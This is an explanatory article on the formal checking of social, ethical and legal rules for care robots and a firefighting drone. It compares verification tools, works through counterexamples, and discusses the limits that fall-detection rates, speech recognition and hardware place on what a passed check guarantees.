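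FRET also generates tests. Each test is a trace of values with an expected verdict, either that a requirement holds or that the robot has violated it. For a requirement that the robot must do p whenever a is true, one test makes a true and p false, and the expected verdict is a violation. The corrected window requirements produced 13 tests. According to Mirani and colleagues, no earlier tool could generate tests from SLEEC requirements automatically. Because the tests are derived from the requirements, they won't reveal mistakes in them, such as wording that lets the robot open a window and keep it shut at the same time.

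| | SLEECVAL (York) | LEGOS-SLEEC (Toronto) | SLEECinFRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks together | Two rules | All the rules | All the rules and ordinary requirements |
| Finds | Conflicts and redundancy | Conflicts, redundancy, over-restriction and insufficiency | Unrealizability |
| Shows the user | The events leading to the deadlock | Highlighted clauses, an example trace or both | A counterexample, and tests |

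Mirani and colleagues demonstrate their tool only on the window example and report no trial with users. The tool doesn't check directly for redundancy or insufficiency, so a team that wants those checks would also need one of the other tools.

### What the York checks found

Getir Yaman and colleagues ran their software on the rules that the five experts had written for the firefighting drone and the dressing robot, with some rules of their own added:

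| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules from the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after repair | 9 | 16 |

The researchers showed the experts every pair the software had reported, in a session of about two hours. The experts confirmed that each pair was a real fault. For each one, they could delete a rule, change it, merge it with another or leave it alone. The drone had so many redundant pairs because it has few capabilities, and several experts had written much the same rule about each. Deleting five rules removed most of the redundancies. To resolve the conflicts, the experts deleted two more rules, split one in two and agreed on common names.

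These results are good evidence that the York checks raise few false alarms, but weaker evidence of how often real projects contain such faults. Nine of the 17 drone rules didn't match the functions of the modelled drone, and most of the experts' rules for the dressing robot used imagined abilities. At least one of the 22 redundant pairs was deliberate, because the researchers' own rules included the two camera rules from their redundancy example.

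The research team and the experts also read through the rules for conflicts and redundancies the software might have missed, and the article does not mention that they found any. However, the 16 rules left for the dressing robot still include the faulty rule for a fallen user, which requires no call in an emergency. Neither York check could reveal this fault, because the rule contradicts no other rule and isn't redundant. An insufficiency check could, but only if someone had thought to list "the user falls in an emergency and the robot doesn't call" as a harm.

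### How long the York checks take

To measure how much computation the checks need, Getir Yaman and colleagues ran them on sets of five, 10, 15 and all 21 dressing-robot rules. They repeated the runs with every time limit multiplied by two, four and eight. The software skips pairs of rules with no event in common, because they can't interfere with each other. This left 49 of the 210 possible pairs to check in the full set. The tests ran on a server with two processors and 2 tebibytes of memory.

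| Time limits in the rules | Longest time for both kinds of check |
|---|---|
| As the authors wrote them | 2,300 seconds (38 minutes) |
| Twice as long | 5,517 seconds (1 hour 32 minutes) |
| Four times as long | 19,123 seconds (5 hours 19 minutes) |
| Eight times as long | Not finished after 6 hours |

Only the full set of 49 pairs failed to finish with the longest limits. The time for conflict checks grew roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, but for redundancy checks it grew exponentially. Redundancy checks took about 2 to 20 times as long as conflict checks, because FDR has to compare two processes instead of looking for a dead end in one.

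Long time limits take a lot of computation because the model needs a new set of states for every second of waiting. Measures increase the number of states further. Three yes-or-no measures have eight possible combinations of values, and FDR has to allow for all eight every second because the values can change at each tock. A fourth yes-or-no measure raises the number to 16.

A coarser clock would reduce the work. If every limit in a pair of rules is a multiple of 30 seconds, one tock can stand for 30 seconds, and a two-minute limit needs four tocks instead of 120. The authors suggest this but hadn't built it into their tool. It would do little for rules that mix short and long limits. One drone rule allows 24 hours for an efficiency test after charging, and if a two-second rule used the same event, the coarser clock would still need 43,200 tocks. Ruling out impossible combinations of measures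 would also reduce the work, but someone would have to list them.

Getir Yaman and colleagues consider these times acceptable during development and point out that separate computers could check different pairs at once. The times are reasonable if the checks can run overnight, but less convenient in a workshop, where a lawyer and a nurse may want to change a rule and see straight away whether that causes a new conflict.

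LEGOS-SLEEC took less than 50 seconds to check each of the nine rule sets in its own evaluation, on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. One of them, a set of 31 rules for the dressing robot, took about 20 seconds. These times aren't directly comparable with the York tool's, because the rules and the definitions of the faults were different. Feng and colleagues decided against a numerical comparison because of the different fault definitions. Still, a gap this large is what one would expect when only one of the methods counts every second.

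### What the Toronto checks found

The Toronto evaluation is the largest so far. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for nine systems. The systems included ALMI, the dressing robot, DAISY, a forest-protection drone and a system that monitors whether a driver is paying attention. The group for each system first reviewed its rules by hand. The developers then ran LEGOS-SLEEC with the group and asked its members which reported faults were real.

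| Fault | Real | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

These figures add up to 68 real faults, but the paper's abstract gives 62. Kolyakov and colleagues, describing a later version of the tool, report 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. Neither paper explains why the counts differ, so the total is best treated as approximate.

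The rules probably had no vacuous conflicts because they had been reviewed by hand, and people can usually spot two rules that always clash. Situational conflicts are much harder to see. Each one involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures, so a person reading the rules would have to imagine the right combination of circumstances to notice the conflict. Eight of the 20 situational conflicts were in the rules for the driver monitor.

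All six false alarms came from the insufficiency check, where people have to describe the harm themselves. The participants had described some harms too broadly, so the software found traces that matched the description but that nobody considered a problem. The dressing robot had three false alarms and only one real case. Insufficiency, which the York tool doesn't check for, was also the most common real fault and the only one found in all nine systems, so the false alarms are tolerable.

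The participants then used the highlighted clauses and example traces to repair the rules, mostly by adding new ones. For a driverless car that gives way to emergency vehicles, they added 20 rules to the original 19 while dealing with 11 faults. Doubling a rule set could introduce many new conflicts, but the paper gives no results from checking the repaired sets. One fault in the driver monitor's rules was too complex to repair in the session.

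The participants said they would rather have skipped the manual review. Skipping it would have saved them at least 10 hours, but some manual review is still needed because software can't check whether a rule means what its author intended.

All eight participants were co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the method, which helps, but they still had an interest in its success. The study also had no control group working without the tool.

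The evaluation also doesn't measure how many faults the software missed. The developers compared its results for vacuous conflicts with those of an older tool, and neither found any, but they had no comparison for the other faults. The number missed probably isn't negligible, because in the later study, the links ChatGPT proposed between event names exposed 13 real faults that earlier checks had missed. A better test would be to plant known faults in a rule set and count how many each tool finds.

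### Explaining faults and suggesting repairs

Finding a fault is of little use if the people who wrote the rules can't understand the report. FDR's counterexamples are lists of events, measure values and tocks, and the York experts asked for an explanation of what had caused each conflict. The first version of LEGOS-SLEEC printed the value of every measure at every moment, although most of these values had nothing to do with the fault.

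Kolyakov and colleagues made a shorter version of this. For a situational conflict, it shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. For an insufficiency, it shows only what is relevant to the harm and lists the rules that mention the same events. They tested both versions with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each person used the old version on one conflict and one insufficiency, and the new version on a different conflict and insufficiency.

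All four were faster with the new version on both tasks. On average, they took 43% less time to understand and resolve a conflict and 52% less for an insufficiency. For an ALMI conflict, the old report listed 15 measures, and people used three of them. The new report listed only those three. The list of related rules helped when it had three entries but much less when it had nine, because reading nine was almost like reading the whole rule set.

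Four people are too few to say how large the benefit is. The new version also completes words as the user types, which saves time however good or bad the report is, and the two versions dealt with different faults. The study measured how quickly people repaired the rules but not whether the repairs were good. The four participants did not write the paper, but the developers designed and ran the test. No independent team carried out any of the evaluations described here.

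The participants in the Toronto evaluation also asked for suggested repairs, which Kolyakov and colleagues list as their next step. The 2025 tool by Kleijwegt and colleagues uses language models to suggest them. This is a sensible use of the models because a checker can test each suggestion. With LEGOS-SLEEC, another run would take less than a minute for a rule set of the size tested so far. The published fix for the smoke conflict was flawed, so repairs written by people need checking too.

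A second run only shows whether the rules still have one of the faults the checker tests for. A model asked to resolve the smoke conflict could suggest deleting the exception in R3, so that the robot calls for help whether or not the person on the floor agrees. R2 and R3 would no longer conflict, and the new set could pass every check even though it removes the person's right to refuse. The checker would flag this only if someone had listed a call after a refusal as a harm.

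## Checking a robot's design against the rules

A robot can break its rules even when the rules themselves have no faults. For example, the programmers of the ALMI robot could give cooking priority over everything else, so that the robot leaves a person lying on the floor. To find such mistakes before deployment, engineers build a model of the robot's control software, pick out the rules that concern it, and have a program check that each rule allows everything the model can do. Getir Yaman and colleagues developed this method for SLEEC rules, using tock-CSP and the model checker FDR, as in their conflict checks.

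### Drawing the control software

The models start as diagrams in RoboChart, a language for designing robot control software. An engineer draws a state machine, in which each box is a state, representing what the robot is doing, and arrows represent changes between states. An arrow can have a trigger, such as a low-battery signal, and a guard, a condition that must be true before the robot can follow the arrow. A box can list actions for the robot to perform when it enters the state, while it stays there, or when it leaves. The engineer can also add deadlines and delays. The diagram leaves out the hardware, so placing a phone call appears only as a named operation.

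The model of the firefighting drone has two main states:

| State | What the drone does there | How it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Init | Reads the wind speed and temperature | If the battery becomes critical, it stops. If the wind isn't strong and the temperature is above 35 degrees, it starts recording |
| Recording | Starts the camera, then checks every second for a nearby person and reads the battery. Sounds the alarm if someone is near | If the battery becomes critical and its charge is too low, it goes home |

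The RoboChart software translates the diagram into tock-CSP automatically. *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes SLEEC-TK, which runs the whole check from one program. The engineer lists the rules to check, and the toolkit reports which ones the model passes and fails. The paper's example checks an ALMI model against three rules. The toolkit had already reported a conflict between two of them, so a failure on either could come from the rules rather than the design.

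The example also includes a check that the model never gets stuck. Without it, a bad model could pass by reaching a point where not even a clock tick is possible. Its traces would end there, and a trace that ends before a deadline can't miss it.

### Choosing which rules to check

A model usually covers only part of what the rules mention. Getir Yaman and colleagues call a rule relevant if the model includes all of the rule's events. One drone rule requires an efficiency test within 24 hours of a full charge, but the model has no event for charging or for the test, so they leave this rule out.

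This filter can hide serious problems. Suppose a design for the ALMI robot receives the smoke alarm but has no way to phone anyone. R2 requires a call, so the robot would break it at every alarm, yet R2 counts as irrelevant because the model has no event for calling. Getir Yaman and colleagues recognise that a robot can't satisfy such a rule once something triggers it, but they still leave these rules out of the check. It would be safer to sort the omitted rules by what the model lacks:

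| What the model lacks | What follows | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | The rule never comes into force in the model | Ask whether the robot needs a way to detect the trigger |
| The required response | The robot breaks the rule whenever it applies | Count it as a failure |
| The forbidden event | The robot can't break the ban | Count it as a pass |

The first row also needs attention, because people still fall in homes where the robot has no fall detector.

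### What conformance means

A design conforms to a rule if the rule allows every trace of the design's model. The two sets of traces aren't directly comparable, because a robot does many things that a given rule doesn't mention. The definition therefore compares only the parts that concern the rule. For a trace $t$ and a rule $r$, let $t{\restriction}r$ be what remains of $t$ after deleting every event that $r$ doesn't mention, but keeping the clock ticks. The design $S$ conforms to $r$ if

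$$\forall t \in \mathrm{traces}(S)\;\; \exists u \in \mathrm{traces}(r):\quad t{\restriction}r = u{\restriction}r$$

and the measures that $r$ uses have the same values in $t$ and $u$ at each of the rule's events.

The drone shows how this works. Rule3 forbids it to go home within five minutes of sounding its alarm, and FDR found this trace of the model:

```
windSpeed.light, temperature.36, CameraStart, personNearby.true,
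batteryCharged.false, SoundAlarm, tock, BatteryCritical, GoHome
```

Deleting everything from the trace that doesn't appear in Rule3 leaves SoundAlarm, one tick and GoHome. Rule3 requires 300 ticks between the two events, so no trace of the rule matches and the design doesn't conform. The published example omits the tick from the shortened trace, but the comparison needs ticks to distinguish a return after one second from a return after five minutes.

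Ticks also make it possible to detect when the robot fails to act. If a response is due within two minutes, the rule's process allows at most 120 ticks before the response. If the robot doesn't respond, the model produces a 121st tick, which the rule doesn't allow.

### Why measures need special treatment

As Calinescu and colleagues explain, a rule that applies above a certain temperature doesn't oblige the robot to have its own thermometer. The robot could get the temperature from the heating system or remember a recent reading, because the rule only governs what the robot does with this information. An ordinary comparison of traces would therefore be too strict, since it would treat reading a thermometer like any other event and require the robot to take a reading exactly where one appears in the rule.

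The York definition therefore lets the design read measures in any order and read extra ones. For the curtain rule, a robot can check the user's distress before or after checking what they are wearing. But the values it reads must match those in the rule's trace, so if the robot has found that the user is underdressed, the trace for a dressed user doesn't justify opening the curtains.

The printed definition doesn't specify what happens if the design never reads a measure, which matters for R3. Consider a robot that calls for help after every fall without finding out whether the person assents. If the checker tries both possible answers, the robot fails because it calls even when the person refuses. If the checker may pick whichever answer makes the trace acceptable, the robot passes because it never asked, so the checker can assume assent. A team can find out which interpretation its software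 uses by testing it with this deliberately bad design.

### The ALMI counterexample, line by line

Calinescu and colleagues describe an ALMI design whose engineers had, by mistake, given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The check against R3 produced a counterexample, in which each tick represents a minute:

| Trace | What happens | Minutes since the fall |
|---|---|---|
| `MealTime` | The user's meal time arrives | |
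| `userOccupied.false` | The robot finds that the user isn't busy | |
| `InformUser` | The robot tells the user, which satisfies R1 | |
| `tock` | A minute passes | |
| `FetchingIngredients` | The robot starts fetching the ingredients | |
| `HumanOnFloor` | The robot detects the person on the floor, and R3 comes into force | 0 |
| `tock, tock, tock` | The robot carries on with its task | 3 |
| `AbandonFetchingIngredients` | The robot gives up the task | 3 |
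| `tock, tock` | Two more minutes pass | 5 |
| `humanAssents.true` | The robot finds that the person assents to a call | 5 |
| `CallEmergencySupport` | The robot calls for help | 5 |

R3 allows four minutes, so the robot breaks it at the fifth tick after the fall, before it has checked for assent. The robot does notice the fall, drop its task, check for assent and call for help, so an engineer who tested only for these steps would probably approve the design.

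The robot reads the person's assent only at minute 5, so the trace doesn't show whether they would have assented when they fell. The verdict is based on the assumption that they would have. If they had refused at first and changed their mind later, R3 would have banned the call for four minutes, and a call at minute 5 would have been lawful.

### Changing the design

Calinescu and colleagues say that the engineers must change the design so that dropping a non-urgent task doesn't delay the response to a fall, but they don't include a revised model. The trace shows two delays: three minutes before the robot gives up its task and two minutes afterwards. Removing either would be enough in this scenario, but removing only the second would be risky because on another day the robot might spend five minutes looking for the pasta.

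In RoboChart, an engineer could put all the routine tasks inside one large state and draw an arrow from it to an emergency state, with HumanOnFloor as the trigger. An arrow like this can interrupt whatever the robot is doing in the state. The dressing robot's model already uses one to let the user abandon dressing. On entering the emergency state, the robot would immediately ask whether the person wants help. The end of the trace would then be:

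```
HumanOnFloor, AbandonFetchingIngredients, humanAssents.true,
CallEmergencySupport
```

A real robot would need longer than this. It might first have to put down a pan of boiling water safely, and a person who has just fallen may be slow to answer. The engineer should add these delays to the model, then check whether the robot can still call within four minutes.

The engineers also have to repeat the check for the other rules. For example, a robot that ignored everything else during an emergency could miss R1's 10-minute limit for telling the user about a meal.

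### The dressing robot: one failure in five rules

Getir Yaman and colleagues checked their dressing-robot model against five of the 16 rules that remained after the repairs described earlier. The other 11 mentioned events that the model didn't include. The model has two state machines running side by side, one for dressing and one for falls and curtains. It passed four rules and failed one. The article prints four of the five rules:

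| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule1 | Finish dressing an underdressed user within 2 minutes, or sooner in a cold room | Passed |
| Rule2 | Open the curtains on request, with exceptions for undress and distress | Passed |
| Rule3 | Call support within 1 minute of a fall, with exceptions for refusals and emergencies | Passed |
| Rule4 | If the user abandons dressing, allow 2 minutes to agree on another try, then call support if the user assents | Failed |

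Some of the passes give less assurance than they seem to. The model signals DressingComplete whenever the robot stops dressing the user, even if it hasn't finished, so a robot that gives up halfway still satisfies Rule1. As the article describes the design, the robot also opens the curtains after every fall without checking what the user is wearing. Rule2 allows this because it applies only when the user asks the robot to open them. Opening the curtains might help rescuers see in, but it exposes an underdressed person to view from the street. An insufficiency check for that harm could find this gap.

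### Why Rule4 failed

The design gives the robot 60 seconds to call support after a fall if the user assents. FDR found a case in which this deadline clashes with Rule4:

1. The user falls.
2. Dressing starts.
3. The user assents to a call, and the robot starts to place it.
4. The robot reads a room temperature of −2 degrees.
5. The user abandons dressing, which brings Rule4 into force.

The design now requires the robot to complete the call within the minute, but Rule4 blocks the call for two minutes to give the user time to agree to another try. Dressing starts after the user has fallen, which is odd, but the design allows it because the two state machines run independently. The temperature is also unlikely, but FDR tries every value in the range it is given.

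The article treats the 60-second deadline as an extra requirement from the design engineer. A domain expert agreed that it was too strict, and the proposed solution was to relax it. But Rule3 as printed contains the same one-minute limit. If the robot waited two minutes to satisfy Rule4, it would break Rule3. A person who had fallen and wanted help would then wait longer because they had also stopped getting dressed.

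The article says that Rule3 and Rule4 don't conflict. This is correct under York's definition, because the robot can satisfy both rules if the user agrees to another try at dressing, which would end the two-minute wait and let the call go through. But it is misleading here, because the rules are compatible only if a person lying on the floor agrees to this within a minute.

The clash also arises only under York's definition, which blocks the call during the wait because the call appears later in Rule4. Under Toronto's definition, a call made because of the fall would break no rule. A better repair would use separate event names for a call about a fall and a call about dressing, so that Rule4 delays only the call about dressing. The drafters could then keep the one-minute limit.

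### The drone: one failure in two rules

For the drone, only two of the nine remaining rules matched the model. One was a revised version of Rule3. The design broke the original rule in the earlier trace, but the experts had since limited the ban to cases where the battery is charged, as part of resolving conflicts between rules, and the design passed this version.

As described in the text, the design could still break the revised rule in one case. If the battery counts as charged when the alarm sounds but becomes critical a minute later, the drone would go home. The ban should still apply, because the revised rule depends on the battery's charge only when the alarm sounds. The diagram may exclude this case in a way that the text doesn't mention.

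The design failed the other rule, Rule13, which requires the drone to go home when its battery becomes critical. If a person is nearby and the temperature is above a set maximum, the drone must sound its alarm instead. Once the drone is recording, the design sends it home without checking again whether anyone is there. Getir Yaman and colleagues conclude that the engineers must change the design, for example by adding that check.

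The check would also miss another possible fault. If the battery becomes critical in the Init state, before recording starts, the drone stops and never goes home. Rule13 has no time limit, so under York's definition this can't count as a violation. Stopping could be harmless if the drone is still on the ground, but it would be serious in the air. With a limit such as "within 1 minute", FDR would report the fault.

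### When the model gets too big

Checking the drone against its two rules took 14 seconds (about 7 per rule), and checking the dressing robot against the four printed rules took 863 seconds (about 216 per rule). Both ran on the same large server as the checks on the rule sets. Getir Yaman and colleagues say the time depends mainly on how complex the robot's model is, but they didn't test how it grows for larger models.

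The growth can be very fast because FDR has to check every combination of states. Two state machines with 100 states each, running side by side, can have up to 10,000 combinations, and a third such machine raises the limit to a million. Measures and clock ticks multiply the number further. Engineers call this state explosion. Adding one feature may turn a check that took minutes into one that runs for hours or uses up the computer's memory. FDR is also not optimised for timed models.

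The main remedy is abstraction, leaving out details that the rules don't depend on. The dressing model has a single operation, Dress, which takes some time and then signals that it has finished. It leaves out how the arms move a sleeve over an elbow. This is enough to check a two-minute limit, provided the modelled time covers the slowest real case.

Engineers can also check the design against one rule at a time, on separate computers if necessary. Unlike a pairwise conflict check, this misses nothing, because any trace that violates the full set of rules must violate at least one of them.

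Engineers can also check the robot in parts. *A compositional approach to verifying modular robotic systems* (2026) does this for a rover that inspects a nuclear site. For a care robot, engineers could check the fall-detection and dressing components separately, but they would also have to state what each component assumes about the other, because the Rule4 failure appeared only when both state machines were active.

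If a model is still too large, engineers can use theorem proving, where software helps build a logical proof about all behaviours without listing them. Getir Yaman and colleagues think this is promising because their tools already generate the necessary formal descriptions of the rules. Theorem proving usually takes more expert effort than model checking, and they haven't yet tried it on their two robots.

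Simulation can handle much more detail, including the arm and the sleeve, but it tests only the runs that someone has time to carry out. If a fault appears in one run out of 10,000, then 1,000 random runs have only about a 10% chance of showing it. A sensible approach is to use model checking for timing and priorities, and simulation for physical details that the model leaves out.

### Other ways to check human-robot interaction

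Researchers were formally checking care robots well before SLEEC rules existed. Matt Webster, Clare Dixon and colleagues applied model checking to the Care-O-bot, a home assistant that *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) lists as working in a "Robot House". Such robots need checking because, as *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains, they can put a life at risk if they give the wrong dose of medicine or fail to raise the alarm when someone falls ill.

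Other early work dealt with how likely a robot was to meet its requirements. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) models a domestic robot and one person on a grid representing the floor of a house. The robot has to serve the person within a time limit, avoid collisions and recharge before its battery runs out. Because people are hard to predict, the robot may change its top speed and its time limit for serving them. The model checker calculates probabilities, so engineers can see how fast the robot can serve the person at a given top speed and how much battery it needs in reserve.

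This kind of analysis estimates how likely a failure is, which conformance checking does not. FDR treats a failure that would happen once in a century the same as one that would happen every week. A probability helps the team decide what to fix first, but its accuracy depends on how well the model predicts people's behaviour. Letting the robot relax its own limits is reasonable for serving a drink but not for R2, where the two-minute limit protects people from a fire.

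Lestingi and colleagues combine models of human behaviour with statistical model checking, which runs a model many times at random and estimates how often it meets a requirement. The method can handle larger models than an exhaustive search, but like simulation, it can miss rare failures. David Porfirio and colleagues approached the problem from interaction design, and in 2020 published work on transforming robot programs to suit their social context.

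Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues studied robots that do some of the ethical reasoning themselves. According to Getir Yaman and colleagues, one of these robots chooses an action by simulating the outcomes of its options, and the researchers verify how it chooses. This approach could help in situations that no rule covers, but the robot's decision is harder to challenge in advance than a written rule.

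More recent tools model software that is closer to what runs on the robot. CONVINCE's *Offline Verification Tutorial* models the robot's software components, its surroundings and its behaviour tree, a chart that determines which action the robot tries next. Users can check this model with SMC STORM, a statistical model checker, or with another tool, SCAN. Engineers could in principle use such a model to check SLEEC rules, but they would first have to translate the rules into properties that these tools accept.

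*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) models dressing as a network of steps with a probability for each move between them, and updates these probabilities from sensor readings and the user's feedback. A check made before deployment could therefore be repeated with updated probabilities for the actual user, who may pull an arm away more often than the designers expected.

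All these methods need a model of how the robot makes decisions. A robot controlled by a single neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements has no state machine for an engineer to draw, so researchers try to generate tests that are likely to make it fail. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) cites FATE-VLA by Kanwal and colleagues (2026) and the "predictive red teaming" of Majumdar and colleagues (2025) as examples. Counterexamples from model checking could suggest further tests. For the ALMI rules, a tester could wait until the robot was fetching the pasta, lie down on the kitchen floor, agree to a call when asked, and time how long the robot took to make it.

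## What a passed check guarantees and what it does not

The dressing robot's design passed its check against Rule3, which covers calling support after a fall. FDR had searched every behaviour of the model and found none that broke the rule. This is a proof about a diagram, and it applies to a robot in someone's home only under four conditions:

- The rules express what their authors meant.
- The events and measures that the robot registers match what is really happening.
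- The robot's software and hardware behave as the model does.
- The home and the people in it stay within the model's assumptions.

If all of these conditions hold, the robot will not break any of the rules the team checked. If one fails, the proof is still valid, but it is no longer good evidence about the real robot. The proof also covers only the checked rules, which for the dressing robot were five of 16.

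### Rules that miss their authors' meaning

Rule3 fails the condition about meaning because, under York's definition, it does not require a call in an emergency. A design that called nobody in an emergency would also have passed. Model checking can't find this mistake because it compares the design with the rule as written, not with what the drafters intended.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the same problem in robots that plan from ordinary-language instructions. If the software translates an instruction into the wrong logical formula, a planner that works correctly will still plan for the wrong task. This matters more as language models take over some of the translation. A 2025 case study by Ramani and colleagues, cited in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), found that GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but the study did not settle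 whether those models had the right meaning.

### Falls that the robot never notices

Getir Yaman and colleagues assume that the robot can always read a measure immediately, and a similar assumption applies to events. In the model, R3's trigger occurs when the robot detects a person on the floor, which may be long after the fall or never. R3 doesn't come into force without a detection, so a robot with its camera unplugged would comply with it.

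Real detectors miss many falls. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, tested a ceiling-mounted depth camera in a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. Two researchers who hadn't seen the system's alerts reviewed 6,272 hours of recordings and counted 74 falls by six residents, of which the system had detected 39. The developers updated the software partway through the study, and the new version detected 23 of 34 falls by residents whose recordings weren't used in the update.

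Detectors tend to score better in a laboratory. *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* describes a different system, which combines a camera with floor sensors and detected 72 of 80 staged falls. The table applies these rates to 1,000 falls.

| Source of the rate | Falls that trigger R3 | Falls that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Staged falls in a laboratory | 900 | 100 |
| Real falls, updated software | 676 | 324 |
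| Real falls, whole study | 527 | 473 |

With the updated software, the robot would miss 324 of 1,000 falls. R3 would not come into force for these falls, so the robot would comply with the rule without helping the people who fell. Some would get up unaided, but R3 would do nothing for those who couldn't. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 34 falls. The study's 95% confidence interval corresponds to between 174 and 505 missed falls per 1,000.

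The updated system also raises false alarms. Only 41.8% of its alerts were real falls, so 676 detected falls would come with about 940 false alerts, each of which would trigger the rule. If the robot mistook someone asleep on the sofa for a person on the floor and got no answer, R3' would require it to call emergency support.

These figures aren't a forecast for ALMI, because the recordings date from 2022 and 2023, the residents had advanced disease, and the camera was fixed to the ceiling. A mobile robot might do worse, since it can't see into the bathroom from the kitchen. Kamo and colleagues left out a 75th fall because it happened outside the camera's view. Wearable sensors are an alternative, but *The evolution of trends and technology in wearable sensors*, a systematic review covering people with neurodegenerative diseases, found detection rates from 60% to 100%. Even a poor detector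 can improve on ordinary care, because the facility's staff recorded only 21 of the 74 falls.

### Answers that the robot mishears

Even if the robot notices the fall and asks whether to call someone, it may mishear the answer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* reports a test of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser on voice commands from 83 older adults. The word error rate averaged 21% for speakers with dementia and about 8% for cognitively normal speakers.

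Suppose that in 1,000 detected falls the person wants help and says "yes". If the robot misheard that word at the same rates, it would miss 210 of these answers if everyone had dementia, or 80 if no one did. Under R3', someone who answers but isn't understood counts as responsive and not assenting. The robot is then forbidden to call for one minute and has no duty to call after that. It could therefore obey the rule without ever calling for help, even while the person was asking for it.

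The two kinds of error compound. Of 1,000 people with dementia who fall and want help, the robot would notice 676 and understand about 534 of those, so it would have a duty to call help for little more than half of the 1,000. The check also misses mistakes in the other direction. If the robot hears "no" as "yes", it calls against the person's wishes but still complies with R3', because it has recorded that the person assents.

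This example shows only the possible scale of the problem, because a word error rate doesn't measure how often a robot misrecognises assent. The answer to a yes-or-no question is easier to recognise than a long command, but someone in pain on the far side of a room is harder to hear. People with speech impairments are probably at greater risk. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* lists one study in which recognition fell from 82% for speech of normal intelligibility to 49% for moderately impaired speech and 24% for severely impaired speech.

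*In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (2025) describes a robot that held therapy sessions with five people with dementia. Its speech recognition failed mostly on follow-up questions. If a robot asks "Are you okay?" and then "Shall I call someone?", the second is a follow-up question. *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) avoided speech input because it tends to be less accurate for older adults. Participants used a touchscreen instead, which someone on the floor may be unable to reach.

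Drafters can reduce the harm by treating an unclear answer as a separate event:

```
A4 when AnswerUnclear then SupportCalled within 1 minute
```

This leads to some unwanted calls but stops the robot from treating a mumbled "yes" as a refusal. The team would have to check A4 against A3, the ban on calling after a refusal, because both would apply if a person gave an unclear answer soon after a clear "no".

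Engineers can also include perception errors in the model by using one event for the fall and another for its detection. A rule that requires a call after every fall would then fail the check for any robot with an imperfect detector. It would be more useful to estimate the probability that a person who falls and wants help gets a call within four minutes. Engineers could do this by running the RoboChart model in PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, but they would still need detection and recognition rates measured with people like the robot's users.

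### From the model to the running robot

A RoboChart model leaves out the hardware. For example, the dressing robot's model includes a phone call operation, CallSupport, with a 60-second deadline for connecting to the network and dialling. Whoever builds the calling function must meet this deadline. FDR assumes it is met, so it never explores a case in which the line is busy for three minutes. The event SupportCalled also marks only the end of the operation, so it doesn't establish that anyone answered.

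Hardware faults fall outside the model for the same reason, unless an engineer has added them to the diagram. A flat battery or a dead loudspeaker can therefore stop the robot from doing something the diagram shows it doing.

Delays between the robot's own components are another difference. Many robots pass messages between programs using ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* that existing mathematical models of this messaging commonly assume a perfect network. Over Wi-Fi, packets get lost. In ROS 2's reliable mode, the sender regularly asks the receiver what is missing and resends it, but both the request and the resent data can also get lost.

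When a large message is split across many packets, losing one can force the sender to repeat the whole message. If a camera image takes 40 packets and the network loses 2% of packets at random, the image arrives complete on the first attempt only 45% of the time. Lee and colleagues recommend splitting messages into pieces that each fit in one packet. A few repeated messages hardly matter for a four-minute limit, but they matter more for a two-second limit, or if they clog the network just when the robot needs to place a call.

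Engineers can measure or bound many of these delays. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) covers methods for calculating how long a chain of programs takes to get from a sensor reading to an action. A team could add the result to the RoboChart model as a delay and repeat the check.

Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data many times a second. Designers therefore have to decide how often to refresh each measure. Consent that the robot recorded correctly can still be out of date.

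### What generated code adds

Generating code automatically from a verified RoboChart model prevents mistakes a programmer could make when translating it by hand, such as leaving out the transition from cooking to the emergency state or typing 40 minutes instead of four. Calinescu and colleagues also say that existing tools can do this translation, and that it ensures the guarantee carries over to the working robot. "Ensures" is too strong, because the translation doesn't cover the fall detector, the code behind CallSupport, or the operating system that decides when each program runs.

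The code generator also has to be correct. *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers* (2017) presented a tool that turned RoboChart diagrams into C++, but left a proof of the generated code to future work. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) used a generator, built into the proof software Isabelle, that preserves the model's meaning. The Haskell code it produced was for animating the model on a computer, not for running a robot.

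### A home outside the model's assumptions

A design can also fail because the world around it changes. Ofcom (2025), the UK communications regulator, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million because, while moving customers from analogue to digital landlines, it disconnected vulnerable people who relied on telecare alarms to call for help from home. BBC News' *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* reported that thousands of customers lost access to their alarms. No robots were involved, but a care robot using one of those lines could have dialled for help on time without reaching anyone.

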